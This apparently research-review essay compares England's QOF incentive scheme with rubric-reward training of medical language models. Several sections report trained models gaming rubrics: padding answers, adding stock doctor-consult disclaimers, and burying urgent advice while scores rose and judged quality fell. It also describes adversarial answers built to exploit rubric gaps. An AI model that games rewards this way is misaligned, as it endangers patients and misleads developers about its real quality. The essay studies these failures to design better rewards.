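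The same bonus could also improve patients' health by 5% if it moved a doctor from 2 hours of measured care and 8 of unmeasured care to 5 hours of each. And if the bonus leads the doctor in the 8 and 2 row to work longer, another 42 minutes of unmeasured care would make up the whole loss.

For a task that the employer can't measure at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the task beside it. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of an uncertain income, the result is:

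best bonus rate = value of an extra hour of measured work − (value of an extra hour of unmeasured work × hours of unmeasured work it displaces)

At 5 and 5, an extra hour is worth the same in both kinds of care, and each measured hour displaces one unmeasured hour, so the best bonus is zero. If the two tasks help each other, more measured work leads to more unmeasured work, and the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if a builder's work is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed wage, however well the employer can measure punctuality. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

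A language model is limited by the space in its answer rather than by working hours. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is leaving the base model without rubric training, since it already answers medical questions with whatever care it learned in earlier training. Rubric training has to improve the answers as a whole, not just on the items the rubric lists.

### Unrewarded care under the QOF

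Nearly all the numbers on neglect in the QOF come from one study. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) analysed the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. The researchers started with 428 possible indicators from guidelines and other published sources. They removed those that couldn't be measured from electronic records and those whose evidence, coding or payment rules changed during the study. Of the 42 that remained, the QOF rewarded 23 and had never rewarded the other 19.

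Nine of the unrewarded indicators were measurements, such as testing the cholesterol of patients with peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs). The other ten concerned prescribing, and six of those covered prescriptions to avoid, such as antibiotics for coughs and colds.

Ho and colleagues included all 19 indicators in their review. After one year, the median indicator was exactly on its earlier trend, so a payer checking for neglect then would have found none. After three years, the median was 1.9 percentage points below trend, with the middle half of the indicators between 5.5 points below and 0.1 above. The measurement indicators fell furthest behind, with a median of 4.3 points below trend, while the prescribing indicators were 0.2 points below.

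Care can improve but still fall short of its earlier trend. Practices tested the cholesterol of 31% of patients with peripheral arterial disease in 2002–03 and 54% four years later, but the figure would have been 64% if the earlier trend had continued. One unrewarded indicator, recording the weight of patients with osteoarthritis, finished well above its trend, perhaps because practices had begun to weigh more of their patients anyway.

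The payments may not have caused the whole shortfall. As with the rewarded indicators, the estimate assumes that earlier trends would have continued, and some projected increases were very steep. Blood sugar testing in patients with heart disease, for example, was projected to rise from 53% to 95.5% in four years, but the increase would probably have slowed even without the QOF. Doran and colleagues checked their method by using two years of data to predict the following year, which was the last before the preparatory year. The errors were small, but predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting four.

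The median loss of 1.9 points was modest, as was the median gain of 0.7 points on rewarded indicators by then. The two figures can't simply be subtracted, because they cover different kinds of care. In Doran's sample, 14 of the 23 rewarded indicators were still significantly above trend after three years.

### Continuity, staff accounts and halo effects

Continuity of care, which means seeing the same doctor over time, was not among Doran's indicators. Ho and colleagues cite a patient survey in which continuity declined slightly but significantly after the QOF began. *The impact of remuneration, extrinsic and intrinsic incentives* (2025), a review of research on primary care teams, also reports that patients were less likely to be able to book their usual doctor in 2007 than in 2003. Their ratings of communication, coordination and overall satisfaction had not changed significantly.

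In several interview studies that Ho's team cites, many practice staff thought the focus on indicators left less attention for unrewarded care and for patients' own concerns. The 2025 review mentions a "dual QOF-patient agenda" in consultations, where the patient comes with a problem and the doctor or nurse also has checks to complete. It also lists a loss of personal continuity as nurses took over more of the routine care of long-term conditions.

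Such accounts can't show how much of the decline was due to the QOF. *What do patients and clinicians think about continuity in general practice* (2025) reports that continuity has been falling for more than a decade in England and other rich countries, and points to rising demand, a shortage of general practitioners and policies that put fast appointments first, as well as the QOF's focus on biomedical care. Critics worried most about the QOF's effect on coordination, personalised care, self-care and patient experience, but Forbes and colleagues found no studies of these effects that met their standards.

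Ho's team reports "halo effects" on unrewarded care. After practices were rewarded for recording risk factors and advising smokers to quit in some groups of patients, they did more of both for groups that earned them nothing. Smokers in the unrewarded groups also smoked fewer cigarettes a day. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, these tasks are complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. Once a nurse has a routine and a computer prompt for asking about smoking, asking one more patient takes little effort.

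The halo effects involve the same activity in different patients, but most of the shortfall in Doran's study was in activities that the QOF did not reward for that condition. A model may behave the same way. If training rewards it for asking about allergies in 200 conversations, it will probably ask in the next one too, but there is much less reason to expect it to get better at admitting uncertainty if no criterion covers that.

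### When judges put the rubric away

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for neglect directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, and separately on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, the strong grader agreed on 92% of criteria with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in the training.

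The panel can separate two causes of a misleading score. If the grader credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the grader has made an error. If the panel prefers the trained model's answer when using the rubric but the base model's answer without it, the rubric is missing something, and better grading won't solve the problem.

The medical run with the strong grader had the second problem. On 500 questions, three judge models given the rubric preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the base model 78.4% of the time. On questions where neither method produced a tie, the two methods gave opposite winners 72% of the time. In nearly all of those cases, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric.

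The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. Mahmoud's team repeated the exercise with HealthBench questions, which the model had not trained on.

| Rating without the rubric | Medical questions: base | Trained | HealthBench: base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
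| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** | **4.64** | **4.41** |

On the medical questions, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or very roughly from 350 words to 950. Unlike the doctor, who took time from unmeasured care, the model had room to write more, and the extra text itself made the answers less concise and less accurate.

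The changes on HealthBench are in the same direction but much smaller. Mahmoud's team notes that HealthBench has a better balance of criteria than the training rubrics. That can't explain the smaller falls in these ratings, because the judges saw no criteria and the trained model was the same. A more likely explanation is that the answers to HealthBench questions were shorter, growing in length by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

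There are good reasons to treat the 78.4% with caution. The judges are language models, and no physicians compared the whole answers. The panel was checked against medical experts' marks only on single criteria, using different rubrics and answers from other models. The judges were also instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a short accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. This is sensible in medicine, but it favours the base model's style. Still, all three judges independently rated the trained model lower on correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

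### Things to include and things to avoid

Mahmoud's explanation starts with two types of criteria. Presence criteria reward something the answer contains, such as a fact, a warning or clear formatting, while absence criteria reward avoiding a fault, such as a false statement or an invented rule. The team had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

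Such an imbalance is easy to create because an author can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but not every way in which an answer might be false, bloated, off topic or too confident. The QOF had a similar imbalance. Doran and colleagues suggest that its emphasis on recommended actions may have drawn attention away from avoiding harmful ones, though their prescribing results only weakly support this.

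During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of presence criteria to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of absence criteria to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can earn those points by adding the same sentence about consulting a doctor to every answer, which may be why the judges' safety ratings did not also rise.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. The model's score rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, on the few criteria that required the grader to check whether statements were true, even though the judges rated its factual correctness lower. These criteria carried only 3.6% of the weight, so they were a small sample of the possible errors.

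Mahmoud's team then looked at how the criteria met, the length of answers and the number of false claims changed together over eight points in training. They compared each answer only with answers to the same question at other points in training, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors. Pooling the answers to all questions would make a high score look like a sign of accuracy.

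As answers met more presence criteria, they became longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The trained model probably made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall. The increase still matters because a patient may act on any one false claim.

These correlations don't prove that the imbalance in the criteria caused the decline. A proper test would train the same model again on the same questions with more weight on things to avoid. Mahmoud's team proposes this but did not do it. The team also trained only one model per setting, so the effect could by chance be larger or smaller in another run.

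### What to do before training starts

The safest time to look for omissions is before anyone writes a criterion, because people who start with the criteria tend to write down what is easiest to check. For a parent who asks what to do about a baby with a fever, a useful list of dimensions would include urgency, factual accuracy, what the answer needs to ask, whether the parent can follow the advice at home, how the answer handles uncertainty, its length, and what it must never recommend. Each criterion can then go under one dimension. If six criteria fall under factual accuracy and none under urgency, the gap is obvious.

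Adding a criterion doesn't always fill a gap. Forbes and colleagues point out that some QOF indicators paid for care plans, reviews and meetings between different professionals, all of which can be part of well-coordinated care. But a practice could earn the points by holding the meeting or writing the plan, without showing that the patient's care was coordinated. A criterion such as "acknowledges the parent's worry" has the same weakness, since one stock sentence will satisfy it. Some dimensions are better left out of the reward and checked by people.

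The next step is to add up the weight on presence and absence criteria. The evidence doesn't establish an ideal ratio, but an example shows why a low share for absence is risky. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for containing no false statement. An extra sentence has a 20% chance of matching one of the facts and a 10% chance of being false. On average it gains 0.2 points and loses 0.1, so adding it raises the expected score. After the first false statement, the tenth point is already lost, so further false statements don't lower the score.

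If the rubric replaces the general criterion with several specific errors, such as a wrong dose or a medicine that is unsafe at the baby's age, a model can still lose points for some further mistakes after the first. Whether enough good points can make up for a dangerous error still depends on how the rubric combines its criteria.

A developer should keep some criteria out of training, to serve the same purpose as Doran's 19 unrewarded indicators. As in his team's study, these held-out criteria should resemble the training criteria in type, because payment affected prescribing and measuring differently, and training may affect facts and warnings differently too. The developer should also apply them at several points in training, since the shortfall in unrewarded care appeared only after the first year of the QOF. If scores on the held-out criteria rise along with the training score, the model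 has probably learned something general, but if they fall, it is neglecting something the training rubric leaves out. A developer who then adds those criteria to the training rubric needs to write new ones for the next check.

Held-out criteria need to cover dimensions that the training rubric neglects, and should preferably come from someone who did not write that rubric. The medical model that the judges disliked improved its HealthBench score from 0.21 to about 0.31, although it had never trained on HealthBench's criteria. Most of those criteria reward content, as the training rubric does, so they leave out much of what it leaves out.

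The last check is to compare the trained model's answers with its base model's, without using a rubric. Judges, at least some of them clinicians, should see each pair of answers in both orders without knowing which model wrote which, and should rate each dimension separately before choosing the better answer. A hundred questions are enough to detect a preference as strong as 78%, because the margin of error is about 8 points. In the HealthBench comparison, the base model won 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A hundred questions could not distinguish that from an even split, but 400 probably could. Finding rare dangerous errors requires a much larger sample or questions chosen to provoke them.

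### Repairing a rubric with deliberate bad answers

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that automates part of this work by testing a rubric for weaknesses before training begins. One language model writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious fault. A grader checks that it earns full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and matters. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the revision has kept the other valid criteria. The process can run for up to seven rounds.

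In one of the team's examples, the answer to "What is the capital of France?" correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, so the answer earned full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% after RubricArmor's repairs and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%, little better than with no repair. The rubrics hardly grew, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

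Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. But its lead over the best competing method was often narrow. On one length-adjusted test, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, scored 42.4 with RubricArmor and 42.2 with an ordinary generated checklist.

None of these tests was specifically medical. The method looks for bad answers that earn full marks, so a rubric can pass every such check and still reward longer answers for collecting more of the available points. This limitation matters for medicine because Mahmoud's trained model raised its score that way, while meeting only about 43% of its criteria by weight. The method also requires many model calls for each question, and if the judge wrongly accepts something as a fault, the repair can add that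 mistake to the rubric.

For a medical rubric, RubricArmor is most useful as a way to find missing absence criteria. Clinicians could review the bad answers it produces and reject those whose supposed fault is acceptable practice. This would take them much less time than inventing bad answers themselves.

### Criteria from clinical guidelines

Rubric writers can also improve a rubric by basing its criteria on clinical guidelines. A reviewer can then trace each item to published evidence and change it when the guideline changes. Guidelines and prescribing manuals also contain warnings against particular treatments, which rubric writers can turn into some of the absence criteria they tend to miss. Doran's team took its six prescribing errors from such sources.

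Forbes and colleagues say that most of the QOF's clinical indicators rest on good evidence but are narrow, each covering a single biomedical aspect of care. Ho and colleagues doubt that such indicators can do much for patients who have several illnesses and take many medicines, because these patients' care depends on coordinating treatments.

Guidelines don't determine which of their recommendations go into the rubric either. The 19 unrewarded indicators in Doran's study also came from published guidelines, established quality measures or a broad professional consensus, and most of the measurements among them still fell behind. Guidelines give a rubric author good grounds for each criterion, but the author still needs the list of dimensions to find what the rubric omits, particularly how to address a worried parent and when to end the answer.

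## Choosing how criteria combine into one score

A rubric can list everything that matters and still score a worse answer higher, because the usual weighted sum lets a model make up for missing a critical item by meeting easier ones. Researchers call this compensation. A September 2026 experiment measured its effect on medical models, and doctors have argued about a similar problem in their own quality scores since at least 2006.

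### One feverish baby, three scoring rules

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a fever. Babies under three months with a fever need to see a doctor urgently, because they can have a serious infection with few other signs. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the parent to get urgent care now, 5 for explaining why, and 3 for each of five items of general advice, such as how to take a temperature and how often to offer feeds. The total is 30 points.

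| Answer | Weighted sum | Two all-or-nothing groups | Weighted sum with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent advice and the reason | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: everything except the urgent advice | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C: urgent advice only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| D: everything except one item of general advice | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The weighted sum gives answer A 15 points and answer B 20, although following B may leave a sick baby at home. The developer could give the urgent advice more weight, but A outscores B only if that weight exceeds 15, the total for the general advice. If someone later adds two more items of general advice, the weight must exceed 21.

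The grouped rule puts the urgent advice and the reason in one group and the five items of general advice in another. An answer gets a group's 15 points only if it meets every item in that group. This removes B's lead but leaves A and B tied. It is also harsh on C, which gets nothing for the one sentence the baby needs, and on D, which loses half the reward for missing a single tip.

The veto sets the reward to zero if the urgent advice is missing and otherwise uses the weighted sum. Of these three rules, only the veto ranks A above B.

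Grouping also changes how much the model gains from each extra item. An item of general advice always adds 0.10 in the weighted sum, but in the group it adds 0.50 if the other four items are present and nothing otherwise. If the model includes each of the other four independently half the time, the extra item adds 0.03 on average. If it includes each 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.33. Grouping therefore discourages adding isolated items, but the model can still earn points easily from a group made up entirely of easy items.

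### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the September 2026 study, looked for this problem in trained models. The researchers used a weighted sum to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, three times each and averaged the results. The medical training questions came from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used, and have roughly 30 criteria each.

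They then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not graded the training answers, to score the models on two sets of HealthBench criteria kept out of training. Rubric coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on the HealthBench Consensus criteria, which concern the main decision.

Qwen3-4B's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at the ordinary HealthBench score would have reported that both models improved. Two judge models that were given no rubric preferred the untrained 4B model's answers, one in 66% of non-tied pairs and the other in 94%.

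One HealthBench user wrote only, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, well over 1,500 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires a suitably urgent referral that is not buried in other text. The other requires the model to find out what it needs to know to judge the urgency, or to give advice for each likely situation. In another conversation, the instruction to call 911 appeared only after 2,165 characters. The model may therefore include the critical advice but put it where a frightened parent could miss it.

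Before training, the researchers also tested the reward by editing the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They repeated the test with the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups and with ProRubric, their own grouped and rewritten rubric.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
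| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With 30 criteria, each is worth a little over 3 points on average, so naming an item gained about as much as meeting two more criteria. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of harmless rewording. Perhaps other sentences still met the criterion, or the base model's answer had never met it. A model could therefore drop its most important sentence, mention one more item and score about 6 points higher. ProRubric gives fewer points for naming things and penalises the needless test, but the key advice is still worth only 2.2 points.

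### Length, grader, drift and training data

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the base model's, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested it and several others on the 4B model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
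| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, moderate drift penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so the test does not completely rule out length as a cause of the problem with appropriateness.

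The trained model also scored lower than the base model under other graders. GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, scored the base model at 33.7 and the trained model at 14.4. With Doubao-lite, which is related to the grader used in training, the score fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8. A developer who tests a model with a grader related to the one used in training may therefore miss most of the decline.

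The KL penalty for drifting from the base model helped only when it was strong. At two weaker settings, appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28 and coverage fell below 29. The strong setting prevented most of the harm, bringing appropriateness back to 49.3. It did so by preventing most of the learning, so coverage was only 1.8 points above the base model's.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, instead raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the base model, and matched ProRubric's HealthBench score. The example answers came from RubricHub, and each was the best of six by rubric score. The rubrics could evidently help to pick out good answers, and the harm appeared only when a model was trained to increase the summed score. However, after imitation training, the 4B model lost 5.7 points on a medical examination and the 8B model lost 12.0 on a difficult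 science test. Still, a developer who has good example answers should try imitation first and report it as a comparison.

Changing the weights did not improve appropriateness, which was 25.3 after the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have made up less than 40% of the total after tripling. A model could also still earn those points with advice buried deep in the answer.

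### Grouped rubrics and failure clauses

ProRubric sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, arranging tests and deciding where the patient should go. A language model does this once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause. The clause names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. During training, the grader gives one verdict per group, which carries the combined weight of the group's criteria.

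One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combines the question's 32 criteria into four groups, with 59 points for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the tests to expect and 20 for clear communication. An answer that misses the emergency but satisfies the other three groups still earns 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. The emergency group also fails if the answer does not say whether the patient may eat or drink, so an answer that sends the patient to hospital but omits this earns no more from that group than one that tells the patient to stay at home.

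Compensation between groups probably explains part of the remaining damage. ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, but the base model had scored 54.1. Answers were still three times as long as the base model's, because adding material still raised the score. The researchers call this a trade-off because the base model's cautious answers met few of the specific criteria. But compared with the base model, ProRubric gained 8.4 points of coverage and lost 17.3 points of appropriateness, which is a bad trade if appropriateness reflects whether the patient gets the right decision. Adding a moderate drift penalty to ProRubric gave a better balance, with 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

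Besides grouping, it also worked to have the grader read the original checklist as a whole and give one mark from 1 to 10. Appropriateness was 36.7, almost the same as with ProRubric, and varied less between runs. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, one overall mark worked best. This method avoids rewriting the checklist but doesn't show the developer which criterion an answer missed.

The study attributes the fall in appropriateness to adding up criterion scores, while Mahmoud's team attributed it to missing criteria, and the results support both explanations. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion recovered 8.2. The new criterion rewarded responses that answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. This is close to what the appropriateness test measures, which gives the criterion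 an unfair advantage, but the gain still shows that the original rubric had left something out. ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1.

All these scores depend on a language model's judgment. On the criteria used for appropriateness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its agreement with physicians was lowest on criteria about how detailed or simple an answer should be. When the two judge models compared whole answers without a rubric, one usually chose ProRubric's answers over the base model's and the other usually did the reverse, so a developer would need clinicians to decide which answers are better.

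The weighted sum still suits tasks where breadth is the goal. On questions asking for a literature survey, the model trained with the weighted sum scored 62.9, while ProRubric's model scored 61.1. A medical rubric can safely add up items that are interchangeable, such as several equally useful tips for keeping a child comfortable.

### QOF thresholds and all-or-none care

The QOF also added up points, but each indicator had a lower and an upper payment threshold. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* (de Wet, McKay and Bowie, 2012) gives the thresholds for 2010–11. Payment usually began when 40% of the relevant patients had received the care and reached its maximum at 90%, or at 60% for some indicators. Blood pressure control in diabetic patients carried 18 points, with thresholds of 40% and 60%. A practice earned all 18 points at 60% and nothing further for bringing more patients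 under the limit. If the points rose evenly between the thresholds, a practice at 50% earned 9.

An upper threshold below 100% allows for patients who refuse treatment or would be harmed by it. It also makes care look more complete than it is. In 2009–10, the average practice earned 93.7% of the available points in England and 97.2% in Scotland.

Nolan and Berwick (2006) argued for all-or-none measurement, which counts a patient only if they received every recommended item of care. When critics objected, Nolan and Berwick answered in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006) that "Trying harder is not the answer." They wanted the measure to expose weaknesses in the organisations that support doctors and nurses, so that good care would become easier to deliver reliably.

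de Wet and colleagues applied the idea to QOF records from nine practices in the west of Scotland. Across the separate diabetes indicators, between 83% and 98.5% of patients had received the care or reached the target, but only 58.4% had done so on every indicator. For heart disease, one practice reached the level for full payment on all six indicators, yet only 71 of its 203 patients met all six. The researchers chose the practices for convenience and counted exception-reported patients as having received the care, so the figures are illustrative. They still show how little a total of separate indicators reveals about the care of any one patient.

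All-or-none scores can also mislead. In one of the nine practices, 94% or more of the patients with chronic lung disease had a flu vaccination and a review, but only 52% had a recorded breathing test. Its all-or-none score was 48%. A practice that reached 78% on each of the three items could get the same score if its omissions were spread at random. The two practices would need different remedies, but the combined score does not distinguish them. It also treats a patient who missed one item like a patient who missed them all, so it can understate the progress of a practice that is improving.

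All-or-none scores are also noisier. Suppose a practice delivers each of ten items of care to 92% of its 100 diabetic patients. If omissions were independent, the average over all the items would have a margin of error of about 2 points. An all-or-none score near 58% would have a margin of nearly 10. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011), who compared the two methods for rating physicians, note that a weighted average gives partial credit and can identify poor performers. All-or-none scores also spread practices further apart, which partly offsets the noise.

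All-or-none scoring can also encourage overtreatment. If an elderly patient meets every target except blood pressure, a doctor paid by such a score has a strong reason to add another drug, even if it makes the patient dizzy and likely to fall. The QOF's upper thresholds reduced that pressure. A language model trained on an all-or-none score could similarly recommend an unnecessary test to complete a group of criteria.

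Hospitals often use all-or-none scoring for care bundles, which are short lists of measures that work best together. *What are effective strategies for the implementation of care bundles on ICUs*, a review of intensive care, includes 36 studies that measured compliance this way. De Wet's team says that bundles usually have three to six items and that better compliance is associated with better outcomes in hospitals, but that the effect in general practice is unknown. A rubric author could likewise use all-or-none scoring only for criteria that are of little use separately, such as a medicine's name, dose and frequency, and score five unrelated tips about fever individually.

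All-or-none groups also magnify grading errors and give the model less to learn from. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 92% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets five criteria has only a 66% chance of credit for all five. Answers also tie more often because fewer scores are possible. When the September 2026 researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) tries to recover the lost information by comparing tied answers in pairs.

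### Vetoes and penalties for critical items

*HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, uses a strict veto that gives the model zero reward if it misses any safety-critical criterion. Models often met 10 of 11 criteria and still scored zero. The researchers consider this right for emergency medicine, where competent work elsewhere can't make up for a lethal error. Many of their critical criteria depend on whether the model placed a particular order, which a program can check in a log. A veto is safest with that kind of evidence, because one grading error can reduce the whole reward to zero.

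*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly softer rule for questions about images, with each criterion labeled essential or additional. An answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, it receives the weighted sum of its criterion scores. The method beat training on right-or-wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 tests, but it combined several changes, so the gain can't be attributed to the veto alone.

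A model learns little from a veto it almost never passes. Suppose the model gives the urgent advice about the baby in 5% of its answers, and the training program samples eight answers at a time. About two thirds of these groups will contain no answer with the advice, so all eight answers will score zero and the model will learn nothing from them. Training the model on good examples first would make the advice common enough for the veto to work.

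*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses fixed penalties. The model loses 2.0 points for missing a safety warning sign, 1.5 for underestimating severity and 3.0 for something clinically contraindicated. When several related failures occur together, only the largest penalty counts, so the model isn't penalized several times for the same mistake.

Penalties preserve some differences in score between bad answers, which can be a disadvantage. If all eight answers about the baby miss the urgent advice, they all lose the same amount, and the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Training then favors the answer with the largest amount of general advice. A veto would give all eight the same score and leave the model unchanged. A veto is therefore better for an error that no other merit should excuse, while a penalty suits serious faults that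 vary in degree.

If a model loses its whole score for failing to recommend urgent care but nothing for recommending it needlessly, it will learn to send every child with a fever to hospital. The training questions should therefore include healthy older children with mild fevers, with a criterion that penalizes needless alarm. The wording of the veto also matters, because buried advice can satisfy "mentions urgent care" much more easily than "tells the parent in the first two sentences to get urgent care now".

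### Dependencies, alternating rewards and uneven graders

Making one criterion depend on another is a less drastic alternative to grouping. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) arranges a question's criteria in a graph and adjusts each one's credit according to the criteria it depends on. In the baby's case, the reason for urgency could earn credit only if the answer also gave the urgent advice. Answer B would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, while answer C would stay at 0.33. This method suits criteria with a natural order, such as a diagnosis and the treatment that follows from it, but someone has to identify the dependencies correctly.

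In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort HealthBench criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication, and train on one category at a time instead of adding them together. While the reward covers only accuracy, extra completeness can't make up for an error. On 1,000 held-out conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 0.716 with this method, compared with 0.690 with the weighted sum. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.788, compared with 0.762.

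Lan's team argues that averaging several kinds of quality makes the scores of competing answers too similar. The variance was 0.10 for the combined reward, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate ones. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a smaller spread does not by itself weaken the training. The order of the training stages also affected the results, and a later stage might undo an earlier one. The reported gains are in rubric score, and in the September 2026 study, rubric score rose while appropriateness fell. Alternating between dimensions may help when one broad dimension dominates the others, but a critical item can still be outweighed by other items in its own dimension.

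Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study how equally weighted criteria can affect the total score unequally when graders give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Suppose a grader gives an average of 0.95 when an answer states a dose and 0.05 when it doesn't, but 0.6 when an answer is kind and 0.4 when it isn't. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.2, so with equal weights, the dose affects the total 4.5 times as much as kindness. Fan's team calls this gap a criterion's reward gain. It reflects how sharply the grader distinguishes success from failure, which is different from how easily the model can earn the points.

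Making all the gaps equal made the rankings worse. With one grader, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Stretching a small gap also magnifies the grader's random errors on that criterion. Fan and colleagues raised the share to 77.2% with clipping, which limits unusually high and low scores. A model trained with clipped scores reached 52.2 on a writing test, compared with 45.8 for one trained with the original scores.

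The right order is defined by the number of criteria each answer meets, so even a perfect ranking would put answer B above answer A. Clipping helps when a grader reports its confidence and some of its scores are extreme. There is no reason to expect it to solve compensation, and the tests did not cover medical training.

### Adjusting for length

Some medical tests now correct the rubric score for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI performance, includes HealthBench Professional, a test of 525 clinicians' questions with a length-adjusted score. The adjustment makes it harder for a model to raise its rank by writing more, and it suits comparisons between models whose answers differ greatly in length. But the adjusted score doesn't show whether a model shortened its answers by leaving out urgent advice.

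A length penalty in training should start at the length a clinician would choose for that kind of question, with more room for a complicated medication review than for a worried parent's question at night. In every rubric-reward run of the September 2026 study, answers lost reward once they passed 4,096 tokens, up to 0.5 at the maximum length. But the weighted-sum model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, or very roughly 3,000 tokens, so most of them probably were not penalized.

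### One score for training, several for testing

Buyers of medical AI don't need the single score that GRPO requires. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* reports that the Health Foundation, an English charity, reviewed measures of general practice and advised against combined scores. Its concerns included that such scores depend on subjective choices and don't show what needs improvement. It suggested letting users choose their own groups of indicators from a menu.

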